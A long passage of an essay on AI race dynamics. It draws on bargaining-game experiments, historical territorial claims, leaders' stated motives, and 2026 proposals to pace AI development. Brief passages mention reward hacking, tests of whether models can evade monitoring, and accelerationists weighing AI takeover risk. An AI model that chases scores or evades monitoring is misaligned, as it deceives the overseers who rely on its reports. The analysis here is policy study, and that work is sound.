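In ultimatum games, people in industrialized societies usually offer 40 to 50 percent of the sum, and responders often reject offers below 20 or 30 percent, even though rejecting leaves them with nothing. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) tested whether responders would still reject low offers when doing so cost them a lot of money. They ran the game in eight villages in northeast India, with sums of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, or about $0.41 to $410. The largest was roughly a year's income. Few proposers would normally make offers low enough for the test, so the instructions nudged them to offer less.

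Responders became less likely to reject a given percentage as the sums grew. At 20,000 rupees, only one of 24 responders turned an offer down. Rejecting a 10 percent offer meant giving up 2 rupees at the lowest stakes, but about five weeks' income at the highest. Similarly, many people would refuse 1 percent of $10, but hardly anyone would refuse 1 percent of $10 million.

Andersen and colleagues' study of the ultimatum game is the best experimental support for the idea that larger stakes make sharing easier. A responder who rejects an offer destroys the prize for both sides, much as a war or a reckless AGI project might, and responders rarely did so when they had a lot to lose. But proposers also offered smaller percentages as the sums grew, so agreement came at the responders' expense.

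Responders also had an easier choice than the weaker side in an AGI race would have. They could not win the whole sum by refusing, and the experimenters paid them what they accepted. A country that was offered a share of the cosmos might hope to win the race instead, and it would have to trust its rival to hand over the share.

### When nobody can refuse

The dictator game removes the responder's power to reject. One person decides how to divide the money, and the other gets whatever is left.

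*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants. In the ultimatum game, larger sums had almost no effect on the percentage offered (0.02 standard deviations). In the dictator game, people gave a smaller percentage when the sum was larger (0.14 standard deviations). If the standard deviation of gifts were about 25 percentage points, that would be a drop of 3.5 points. The dictator game effect was larger in studies with a wider gap between small and large sums.

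Andersen and colleagues found lower offers in ultimatum games at high stakes, but few other studies used sums that large. Karagözoğlu and Urhan reviewed the same kind of experiments and found no clear common result. The safest conclusion is that the percentage people offer changes little across the stakes most researchers can afford.

The difference between the ultimatum and dictator games resembles the difference between bargaining before and after someone has won the AGI race. While the race is open, each side can still refuse a deal and make the other worse off, as in the ultimatum game. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could set the terms alone, as in the dictator game.

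In a 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games by Engel, which Larney and colleagues cite, dictators gave away 28 percent on average. That is far more than the 0.1 percent that would give the loser most of what it wanted in the logarithmic examples. But 36 percent of dictators gave nothing, and a generous average does not make a race less dangerous if a third of winners might keep everything. In the earlier example of a side promised half of the total, a 36 percent chance of getting nothing new would make that side accept a failure risk of about 37 percent to take 90 percent.

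Trust may also weaken as the sums grow. In the trust game, one person sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return. *Does stake size matter in trust games* (Johansson-Stenman, Mahmud and Martinsson, 2005) found that people in rural Bangladesh sent a smaller fraction when the stakes were higher, though most still sent a substantial part. In the public goods game, where each person chooses how much to pay into a fund that benefits the whole group, one study that varied the stakes found no effect on cooperation.

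### Playing governments and companies

Role-playing exercises come closer to the politics of an AGI race. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies as the technology advances, and they can compete or negotiate. Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri (2025) report what the organizers saw in 43 games over four years. Races destabilized the simulated world, and teams often reached international agreements, but these proved fragile.

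This fits both the prediction of more racing and the commitment problem, but the evidence comes from the organizers' observations. They did not run a controlled comparison in which they randomly told some teams that the winner would take the galaxies and others that it would take a market. The players may also have gambled more freely than they would in office because they knew that a simulated disaster would not hurt them.

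### From a jackpot to a galaxy

The largest sum in the Indian villages was 1,000 times the smallest, and the largest jackpot on *Golden Balls* was about 35,000 times the smallest. Together, 10^20 stars like the Sun put out about 2 × 10^33 times as much energy as humanity uses. No trend measured over three or four tenfold increases can be extended over 33 more. If players in the dictator game gave two percentage points less with each tenfold increase in the stakes, for example, their average gift would fall from 28 percent to zero after 14 of them.

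Even the largest sums were too small to test whether people eventually stop caring about getting more. A year's income or a £100,000 jackpot can change someone's life, but it leaves many wants unmet. The argument that sharing would take little sacrifice applies to people whose wants are nearly satisfied, and no experimenter can make participants that rich. The contestants' greed at £50,000 is therefore only weak evidence that they would be greedy with a galaxy at stake.

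The losers' lives also went on much as before. One contestant on *Golden Balls* lost £50,075, his half of the largest jackpot, when his opponent stole it, but he kept his job, his home and his rights. None of the experiments with different stakes made losing permanent, so none could test whether believing that AGI decides who controls the cosmos raises risk-taking by lowering the loser's share.

The players were also individuals playing for their own money. A president who shared the cosmos would be giving up something that belonged to other people, and might feel less free to be generous. Officials also have advisers, laws and time to think, which could make them either more careful or better at justifying a power grab. Age may matter too. Among 20-year-olds on *Golden Balls*, men were more than 20 percentage points less likely to split than women, but men became more cooperative with age,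 and from about 46 they were more likely to split than women of the same age. Van den Assem and colleagues could not tell whether this came from growing older, belonging to an earlier generation or having more money, so it isn't a good reason to expect older leaders to share.

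## Have states shared or scrambled for unclaimed territory before?

Governments have often had to deal with territory that none of them yet controlled, with high stakes and years to decide. In much of the record, states agree easily while a territory is hard to use and nobody knows who would gain from it, but the agreement weakens as using the territory becomes practical. Some cases break this pattern, and they matter most for a contest over other galaxies. The word "unclaimed" reflects the claimants' view, since people already lived in most of the land that European states divided.

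### A line through an unmapped ocean

When Columbus returned to Europe in 1493 from his voyage to the Caribbean for Castile, Portugal claimed the islands he had found and prepared a fleet to take them. Pope Alexander VI gave Castile everything beyond a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands, which left Portugal less ocean than it wanted. The two crowns then negotiated directly, and in the Treaty of Tordesillas of June 1494 they moved the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal would own all lands east of the line and Castile all lands west of it, discovered or not, forever.

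The negotiators took only a few lines to divide a part of the world that hardly any European had seen. They haggled only over a strip where Castilian ships already at sea might have found something, because news of a discovery could arrive within days. Anything those ships found by June 20, 13 days after the signing, would go to Portugal if it lay in the first 250 leagues and to Castile if it lay in the remaining 120. After that date, the general rule would apply.

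They also agreed to send a joint voyage within ten months to mark the line, with equal numbers of pilots and astrologers from each side. The voyage never took place, and nobody settled how long a league was. The uncertainty mattered little until Portugal reached the Moluccas in 1512, the only islands where cloves grew. Spain argued that the line ran around the globe and put the islands on its side. A conference in 1524 failed, and in 1529 Portugal paid 350,000 gold ducats for Spain to drop its claim. The value of the cloves made a deal harder to reach, but Portugal could still buy Spain out.

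The treaty lasted until 1750 but was loosely observed. Portuguese settlers pushed far across the line in Brazil, and Spain colonized the Philippines, which lay on Portugal's side. France, England and the Netherlands never accepted a division that left them nothing. The World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* notes that the negotiators did not consider the people living in these lands.

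### The partition of Africa

European states controlled about a tenth of Africa in the 1870s and about nine tenths by 1914. Fourteen states met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to set some rules for claiming territory, and no African government took part. A state that claimed new territory on the coast had to notify the others and keep enough authority there to protect existing rights. These rules rewarded whichever state established a presence first.

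In some places the land could soon be used, since steamships, quinine and machine guns had made Africa's interior easier to reach and conquer. Much of the land, however, promised no foreseeable profit. States took land they did not yet want so that rivals could not have it. Lord Rosebery, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended expansion in 1893 as "pegging out claims for the future".

The powers that partitioned Africa mostly avoided war with each other over it until 1914. British and French troops confronted each other at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in 1898, but France withdrew. Africans suffered the violence. In the Congo, which the other powers had recognized as the Belgian king's possession, forced labor, disease and famine may have killed millions. A bargain that keeps the peace among strong states can therefore still be disastrous for the people excluded from it.

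### How a race for land uses up its value

The economists Terry Anderson and Peter Hill reason in *Establishing Property Rights in Energy* (1981) that claimants will spend up to the full value of an unowned resource to own it. If the rules make them compete through effort, that effort can use up everything they stood to gain from ownership. Their later paper, *The Race for Property Rights* (1990), applies this reasoning to homesteading, where the rush to claim land used up much of its value.

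Suppose a plot will be worth $1,000 when a railroad arrives in 15 years, and anyone who farms it before then loses $100 a year. If the first settler gets the plot, someone who arrives one year before the railroad gains $900, ignoring interest. A rival would therefore come two years early for $800, and so on, until somebody settles ten years early and gains nothing because the farming losses equal the plot's whole value. If the government auctions the plot instead, the winner may also pay $1,000, but can stay away until the railroad comes, and the government keeps the money.

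Contenders waste less when one of them has a clear advantage. A settler who loses only $60 a year has to arrive just before the others would break even, ten years early, and so loses $600 and keeps $400. In a race to AGI, developers give up safety as well as money, and the race models similarly imply that a developer with a large lead can be more cautious.

Settlers sometimes avoided the waste. Those who arrived before the government opened the land formed claims clubs, which registered each member's claim and settled disputes. Most clubs did not limit acreage, and some did not require members to live on their land. Members kept whatever they saved, so they had a reason to limit waste. Congress had no such stake. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, to own 160 acres, a settler had to live on them for five years or pay $1.25 an acre after six months. Anderson and Hill argue that this put too many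 people on plots that were too small and led them to plow land better suited to grazing.

*The Costs of Free Land* (Bohanon and Coelho, 1998) compares Oklahoma land rushes, in which people raced to reach surveyed lots, with a land lottery. A lottery removes the reason to hurry, because arriving early does not improve anyone's odds.

Douglas Allen and Bryan Leonard dispute the view that homesteading was simply wasteful. In *Why the Rush?* (Allen and Leonard, 2026), they argue that it secured American control without military force by moving millions of people into particular areas. On this account, the government accepted the waste because others, including Native nations, contested the land. A state that feared losing the Moon or the asteroids to a rival could subsidize early settlement for the same reason, even if each settlement lost money.

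Homesteading seems to have done lasting local harm, whatever the government gained. *There's No Such Thing As Free Land* finds lower property values, incomes and education today in areas with more exposure to homesteading. This supports Anderson and Hill's criticism of the policy, but it does not show how much of the harm came from racing rather than from plot sizes or other rules.

### Antarctica

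In 1959, twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes. Seven of them claimed parts of it, and some claims overlapped. According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023), the United States and Russia also maintain a "basis of claim".

*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), in the United Nations' treaty series, left open who owned Antarctica. Under Article IV, no state gives up its claim or has to recognize another's, no state may make a new claim, and nothing a state does while the treaty is in force strengthens its case. A state therefore gains no land by building a base, which removes the reason to rush. Each voting member may inspect any station at any time. The treaty has no article on minerals, which were far out of reach under ice up to 5 kilometers thick, according to Discovering Antarctica, an educational website.

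When states turned to Antarctic minerals, they first tried to regulate mining. Nineteen signed a convention adopted in 1988, but the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* lists no ratifications. Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, refused to sign in 1989, France joined him, and in 1991 the parties banned mining. This runs against the pattern, since the agreement became stricter as governments began to think about use. But no company was close to mining, so nobody lost income from the ban.

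Until 2048, every voting member would have to agree to lift the ban, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. After that, a review conference could propose a change by majority, but the change would take effect only if all the states that were voting members in 1991 ratified it.

Krill, the small crustaceans that fishing fleets already catch in Antarctic waters, have been much harder to protect. *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026) reports that governments left their October meeting with no new marine reserves or revised fishing rules, while pressure to expand the harvest grew. The proposed reserve off the western Antarctic Peninsula was one of the proposals that failed, according to *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026).

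The need for unanimity keeps mining forbidden until everyone agrees to allow it, but lets fishing continue under existing rules until everyone agrees to tighten them. The starting rule, which states choose when little is at stake, tends to survive because one objector can block any change.

There are signs of strain on land as well. Russia says it has conducted most of the marine surveys of East Antarctica's potential 70 billion tons of oil and gas. Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025) also notes that the parties' 2005 rules on liability for environmental emergencies were still not in force 20 years later.

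### The deep seabed

Some of the seabed beyond national waters is covered with lumps of metal ore. By the 1970s several companies expected to mine them soon, and developing countries wanted a share. The 1982 Law of the Sea convention treated these minerals as the common heritage of mankind and created an international authority to license mining. A company had to propose two sites of equal estimated value. The authority would choose one to reserve for developing countries or its own mining arm, so the company had no reason to offer a worthless site.

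The United States, Britain and West Germany, whose firms were among the most likely to mine the seabed, refused to sign the convention. They objected to limits on production and to a duty to transfer technology. Metal prices then fell, mining became a more distant prospect, and a revised agreement in 1994 dropped the terms they disliked most. Britain and Germany joined, but the United States never ratified the convention. The British and German decisions fit the pattern, though the revised agreement had also given them most of the changes they wanted.

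Interest in seabed mining returned as demand for battery metals grew. In April 2025 President Trump ordered faster permits under a 1980 American law that bypasses the International Seabed Authority, and a mining company applied within days.

### From the Outer Space Treaty to rival Moon bases

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 covers everything beyond Earth, so it legally applies even to other galaxies. Article II bars states from appropriating any of this territory, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to this because neither was close to using anything on the Moon, and neither knew which of them would gain the most from it.

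The rule also suited the superpowers. Freeman (2025), in *The impact of US-China strategic competition on the idea of space*, explains that they valued freedom of access, while many other states read the treaty as a promise that everyone would benefit. Some equatorial countries wanted sovereignty over the orbits above them where a satellite stays over one spot, but they won little support. Those orbits were the part of space already valuable, and free access favored the states with rockets.

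An attempt to share the proceeds of the Moon's resources failed. The 1979 Moon Agreement declared those resources the common heritage of mankind, like those of the seabed, but fewer than 20 states have joined, and the United States, Russia and China have not.

National laws have filled the gap. A 2015 American law entitles citizens to own what they extract from asteroids and other bodies, and Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws. *Race for Space Law*, Ari's commentary on the US-China rivalry, describes two readings of Article II: it may forbid only claims to a whole body such as the Moon, or it may also forbid owning material taken from one. Early drafts of the treaty suggest that its drafters meant the broader ban.

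The Artemis Accords, nonbinding principles that the United States launched in 2020, favor the narrow reading. Fifty-six states had signed by July 2025. Signatories affirm that extraction is not inherently national appropriation. The Stimson Center, a policy research organization, finds this hard to reconcile with the treaty's ban on appropriation "by means of use". Taken far enough, the narrow reading would let a company dismantle an entire asteroid and own all of it, even though no state had ever claimed the asteroid.

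The Accords also provide for "safety zones" around each country's operations. Supporters say these prevent accidents, while skeptics fear a land grab. China and Russia have not joined and are building a rival program, the International Lunar Research Station. Water ice lies mainly near the Moon's poles, so both programs may want the same few places. The Stimson Center sees no clear legal basis for settling overlapping claims.

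Freeman also documents how the United States and China reversed their positions on calling space a global commons. American officials long used the term, but a 2020 executive order rejected it. China used to reject it as a cover for American dominance, but its ambassador to the United Nations adopted it in 2024. Neither country's position looks like a settled principle. Over the same years, space mining came closer to being practical and China became a serious competitor, so it is unclear from the reversal which change weakened the agreement.

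### Where the pattern breaks

| Case | How near use was | Who was left out | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tordesillas, 1494 | Remote for most of the area | Other European states and all inhabitants | Held loosely between the two crowns until 1750 |
| Africa, from the 1880s | Near in places, speculative elsewhere | Africans | Partition within about 30 years |
| Antarctic land, 1959 | Remote | States without research there have no vote | Claims still frozen |
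| Antarctic krill | Under way | The same states | No new reserve in ten years |
| North Sea, 1960s | Near | States without a coast there | Neighbors divided the seabed |
| Deep seabed, 1982 and 1994 | Seemed near, then remote | The United States, by choice | Revised, now under pressure |
| Outer space, 1967 | Remote | States without rockets had little influence | Text intact, meaning in dispute |

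Countries around the North Sea agreed on how to divide it even though they could soon exploit its resources. Anderson and Hill write that once companies found oil and gas there, these countries moved immediately to define their rights. It helped that they were few, had to keep living beside each other, and already had a 1958 convention that suggested a line midway between coasts. Germany disputed its share but went to court rather than to war. Secure borders also benefited every side, since companies would not drill where ownership was in doubt.

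Dividing territory peacefully does not guarantee that each state will allocate its share efficiently, and Britain then wasted part of the savings from agreeing on borders. Instead of auctioning licenses, it awarded them to the companies that promised to explore the most, and their minimum exploration programs came to at least £80 million. Anderson and Hill argue that much of this drilling was too early or unnecessary.

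Africa is the more worrying exception, because states scrambled for it even though much of it had no foreseeable use. Remoteness reduces competition for territory only if claiming it early brings no lasting advantage. Article IV removed any legal advantage from early activity in Antarctica, whereas a fort and a few officials in Africa could exclude a rival for good. If the first probes to reach a galaxy can hold it forever, as the third claim in the cosmic belief supposes, then claiming galaxies early would bring a lasting advantage, as it did in Africa, however long it takes to reach them.

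The balance of power may explain these cases as well as remoteness does. Castile and Portugal could hurt each other, as could the superpowers in 1959 and 1967. Most of those who got nothing could not do serious harm to the states that excluded them. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations, but a decisive lead in AGI would remove both sources of restraint, because the leader would know it was going to win and the others could no longer hurt it.

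### When to make a deal on cosmic resources

Both explanations favor an agreement before anyone has a clear lead in AGI. So does the earlier insurance calculation, since a side that is nearly sure of winning will hold out for much more.

The time available may be short. The Outer Space Treaty had been in force for 48 years when the American mining law put its meaning in doubt. If AGI brings a century of technological progress in less than ten years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, 48 years' worth would take less than five. A state can also leave the treaty with one year's notice, which gives other states little protection if the one leaving might gain a decade's worth of technology in that year.

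The drawback of signing early is that agreements reached easily tend to leave out the hard questions, such as the length of a league or the meaning of "use". On frontiers where governments granted legal title long before they enforced it, violence could break out between the people occupying the land and those who held title to it. An early deal on space would therefore have to specify what happens by default when states later disagree. The Antarctic record suggests banning an activity until every party agrees to lift the ban, rather than allowing it until every party agrees to restrict it.

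Governments could do this without dividing the galaxies, by copying Article IV and agreeing that nothing anyone launches before a certain date counts towards ownership. But inspectors can visit an Antarctic base and its owner can abandon it, whereas nobody can recall a probe moving at nearly the speed of light. A freeze on claims would therefore have to be a freeze on launches, with the kind of enforcement that the proposals for deep space try to provide.

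Belief in a cosmic prize makes it hard to time an agreement on sharing space. Governments could give up sovereignty over the stars in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty because they never expected to have it. A government convinced that AGI will settle who owns the galaxies would know what it was giving up, and might bargain as hard as Spain and Portugal did over cloves. A government that finds the idea absurd would sign more readily, but has little reason to spend diplomatic effort on an agreement. The Moon is a more practical place to start, because both lunar programs already need an agreed reading of Article II, and whatever they accept for ice at the lunar poles will set the precedent for everything farther out.

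## Do governments and AI companies race for cosmic reasons?

Elon Musk gives cosmic reasons more openly than anyone else who runs a leading AI company. Other company heads and officials mostly cite money, security, national standing or fear of a rival, although several also expect AI to make it possible to settle the galaxy. These public statements are weak evidence of their motives, because leaders choose reasons that appeal to voters, investors and staff.

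### Musk, Mars and the accelerationists

In February 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over his AI company, xAI. Musk announced that the combined company would "extend the light of consciousness to the stars" and argued that in the long run AI could grow only in space. He proposed a million satellites to serve as orbital data centers, as a first step toward using the Sun's full power. Launching a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing power per ton, would add 100 gigawatts of computing capacity a year.

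At that rate, capturing even a millionth of the Sun's output would take nearly four billion years. The cosmic part of the plan therefore depends on much faster growth later, and investors today can judge only the data-center business. xAI also had an ordinary reason to merge. It was spending far more than it earned, and the merger gave it access to SpaceX's revenue and investors.

In private talks in 2017, Musk and OpenAI's other founders discussed turning it into a company. By OpenAI's account, Musk demanded majority ownership and full control, and said he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. OpenAI published this account during a legal fight with Musk, so it had a reason to make him look bad. An email from the time, made public through the lawsuit, points to another motive. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote to Musk that they both feared Demis Hassabis,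 the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. Sutskever objected that Musk's terms would let Musk become a dictator instead.

A desire for a fixed $80 billion can be satisfied, so someone with that goal would be less eager to race once they had the money. Musk's fortune has since grown to many times that sum, and xAI is still racing. He may now think the city will cost more, or he may have wanted other things all along.

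Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, gives a cosmic reason to move fast that has little to do with who wins. Its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, presents the spread of intelligence through the universe as a process that people should help along. The writers feel no special loyalty to biological life and expect intelligence will have to move to non-biological materials to reach the stars.

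Someone with these values might not regard losing control of AI as a complete disaster. Suppose a person doesn't care who wins and thinks that moving fast would make a safe outcome 1 percent better. If they place no value on an AI takeover, they will accept a takeover risk of up to about 1 percent in return for speed. If they value a takeover 90 percent as much as human success, because the AI would settle the galaxies anyway, they will accept up to about 9 percent. If they value the two equally, they will accept any risk. These numbers are only illustrative, and many accelerationists simply think a takeover is very unlikely.

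### What other company heads say

Several other leaders expect space settlement soon, but they describe it as something that will follow AGI, not as territory to win from a competitor. Hassabis told *Wired* in 2025 that people could begin to colonize the galaxy around 2030. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote the same year that space colonization might begin within about a decade.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he avoids talking about uploaded minds and space exploration because he thinks it makes people take claims about AI less seriously. A company's public silence about space is therefore poor evidence that its leaders never think about it.

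The reasons Amodei does give are medical and political. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he joined the field to speed up treatments for major diseases. He also rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This fear of a rival's rule would be a reason to race even if nobody could ever leave Earth. In a 2026 essay quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, makes a more national argument for measures that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals.

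In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describe "commercial, national, and human" ways of looking at AI development. They argue that competition gives people choice and keeps power from concentrating, and that countries increasingly regard the most capable systems as vital. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they prefer a competitive ecosystem to a race with a single winner. This position is very different from Altman's 2019 remark about capturing the light cone.

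### What governments say

The White House gave the American government's reasons for racing in *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Its opening describes a race for "global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set technical standards and gain economic and military benefits. It cites the race to the Moon as a precedent, which the United States won and the White House wants to match in AI.

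President Trump himself has been blunter, declaring in 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). He has also said that AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that he increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, which makes prestige one of his motives. At a summit in India in February 2026, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promoted American leadership and rejected global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

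American officials' frequent use of the word "superintelligence" is weak evidence of what they expect from AI. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, so the term now covers ordinary AI software.

Other states give similar reasons. In 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it knew. Russia did not become a leading AI power, so believing that AI decides who rules the world does not always lead a state to make a serious attempt to win the race.

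In its 2017 development plan, China's State Council called AI a new focus of international competition, linked it to national defense, and aimed to make the country a world-leading center of AI innovation by 2030. The 2025 AI Plus policy concentrates on getting AI into industry and everyday services. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), published in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, emphasizes danger more than ambition and warns that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

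Officials worry about territory beyond Earth, but mostly when they discuss space policy rather than AGI. For example, Ye Peijian, a leader of China's lunar program, has compared the Moon and Mars to disputed islands and warned that whoever arrived first would keep others out. In 2025 NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, ordered work on a lunar reactor, partly because the first country to build one might declare a keep-out zone.

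| Reason for racing | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | OpenAI on commercial competition | Growth and technical standards in the US plan; adoption targets in China |
| Military advantage | OpenAI on cyber defense | Military benefits in the US plan; national defense in China's 2017 plan |
| Prestige | Rarely stated | Trump's legacy; the comparison with the race to the Moon |
| Fear of a rival's rule | Amodei on authoritarian states; OpenAI's founders on DeepMind | Putin's prediction about who will rule the world |
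| Cosmic aims | Musk on the merger of SpaceX and xAI | Absent from these AI policies; nearby territory appears in space policy |

A leader who already thinks that losing the AI race means permanent subjection would accept only slightly more risk if the prize also included the galaxies. The belief that "whoever wins AI, wins" accounts for most of the added danger, even when it makes no reference to space.

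### What they have signed and proposed

Leaders of six companies (Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) put their names to the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Each company promises four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
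2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but they did not choose a common auditor or testing method. Trump called the document "morally binding". No court can enforce it, although it leaves room for later laws. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting without signing.

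Gan noted that the Accord sets no limit on speed. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent, while *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. A company could sign for any of the motives in the table, because the promise does not reduce the advantage of reaching AGI first.

The late November proposals went further. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would raise the limits as safety improved and people became more capable, and each lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the thresholds partly on how well a model predicts text (its perplexity) after pretraining, the first stage of training.

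Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that perplexity alone would be a poor limit. After pretraining, labs use reinforcement learning to teach models to write code and solve problems. This can make a model much stronger without changing its pretraining loss, which determines perplexity.

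Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models shows the difficulty. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to OpenAI's proposal for an AI "speed limit", gives the figures. A lower loss means better prediction, and the score combines many tests of ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
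| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would add tests of whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors with offices inside the labs, and a waiting period before a lab uses a new model to build the next one.

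Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limit would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing down. They add that developers could game it, for example by training a very capable model that never learns the letter Z and so scores poorly at predicting ordinary text.

Support for a common limit is weak evidence of why someone is racing. If every lab slows equally, the order of finish stays the same, so an actor that wants the galaxies can accept the limit as easily as one that wants profits. Slowing down unilaterally is better evidence because it gives up part of a lead. OpenAI reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed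 pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In Gan's model, delay reduces a racing lab's expected payoff by 2.75 percent a month, so six weeks would reduce it by about 4 percent.

Outsiders cannot easily check such claims. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company kept releasing products in the meantime. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent the morning the news came out. That looks odd if investors thought a six-week delay could lose the company control of the future, but an index was adding the stock the same day, and the blog says it cannot separate the two effects.

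Amodei's fear of authoritarian states suggests a better test of motives. If slowing down would not give China the lead, anyone who still refuses to slow down must have another reason. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Chinese labs save time by copying the outputs of American models and reusing proven methods, so an American slowdown would also leave them less to copy and reuse. The article concludes that restricting American labs' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, and that holding back releases might not shrink it at all.

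Other critics doubt that a company can both lead the race and make it safer. Amodei argues that a leading lab pulls others toward safer practices. thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead also draws others into racing to superintelligence. In Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

### Can talk of a race start one?

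Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study AI at the University of Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. Such talk makes a rival's progress look like a threat, which discourages the open discussion and joint work that safety needs. If it starts a real race, developers have a reason to cut corners on safety and the risk of conflict grows. Winning would also be dangerous because it would concentrate power in the winner. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to present AI as a shared project that benefits everyone.

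Whether talk of a race can start one depends on what each side already prefers. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised scores, mutual restraint is worth 5 to each country, racing alone 3, mutual racing 1, and restraint against a racing rival 0. If a country thinks its rival will race with probability q, restraint is worth 5(1 − q) and racing is worth 3(1 − q) + q, so restraint is better as long as q is below two thirds. Talk that raises a government's estimate of q from 20 to 50 percent would not change its choice, but talk that raises it from 60 to 70 percent would make it race. Under the scores that supporters of racing use, racing is better whatever a country expects its rival to do, so talk has no effect unless it changes the scores.

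In the late 1950s, for example, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States went on to build about a thousand. The false alarm was one of several causes of the buildup, since military services and manufacturers also wanted the weapons.

Later work partly supports the argument. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the question in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) and concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance came almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Rendall and colleagues agree that China was not visibly racing in 2026. They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from policies that treat China as a threat, and warn that the story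 could push China into a real race.

They also find that the United States has not always behaved like a country in a decisive race. It repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that AGI would decide who controls the cosmos would be very unlikely to let its rival buy the chips to build it.

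Other evidence suggests that race talk has less influence. Imbrie, Dunham and colleagues, in *Mainframes* (2020), studied more than 4,000 English-language articles on AI over seven years. More articles described AI as a competition over time, but they made up a shrinking share of the total. The study ended before the chatbot boom, so it may not describe today's debate. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, though he thought competition could still lead states to deploy unsafe systems.

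China's conduct is the hardest fact to reconcile with the strong version of the argument. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and loud American talk of a race has continued. If talk quickly caused racing, China should have responded by now, and Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that it has. But China may have lacked the chips to race, and outsiders would not see a secret program. Some Chinese companies have also begun to name superintelligence as a goal, as Alibaba did in 2025.

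### Should people publicize the cosmic stakes?

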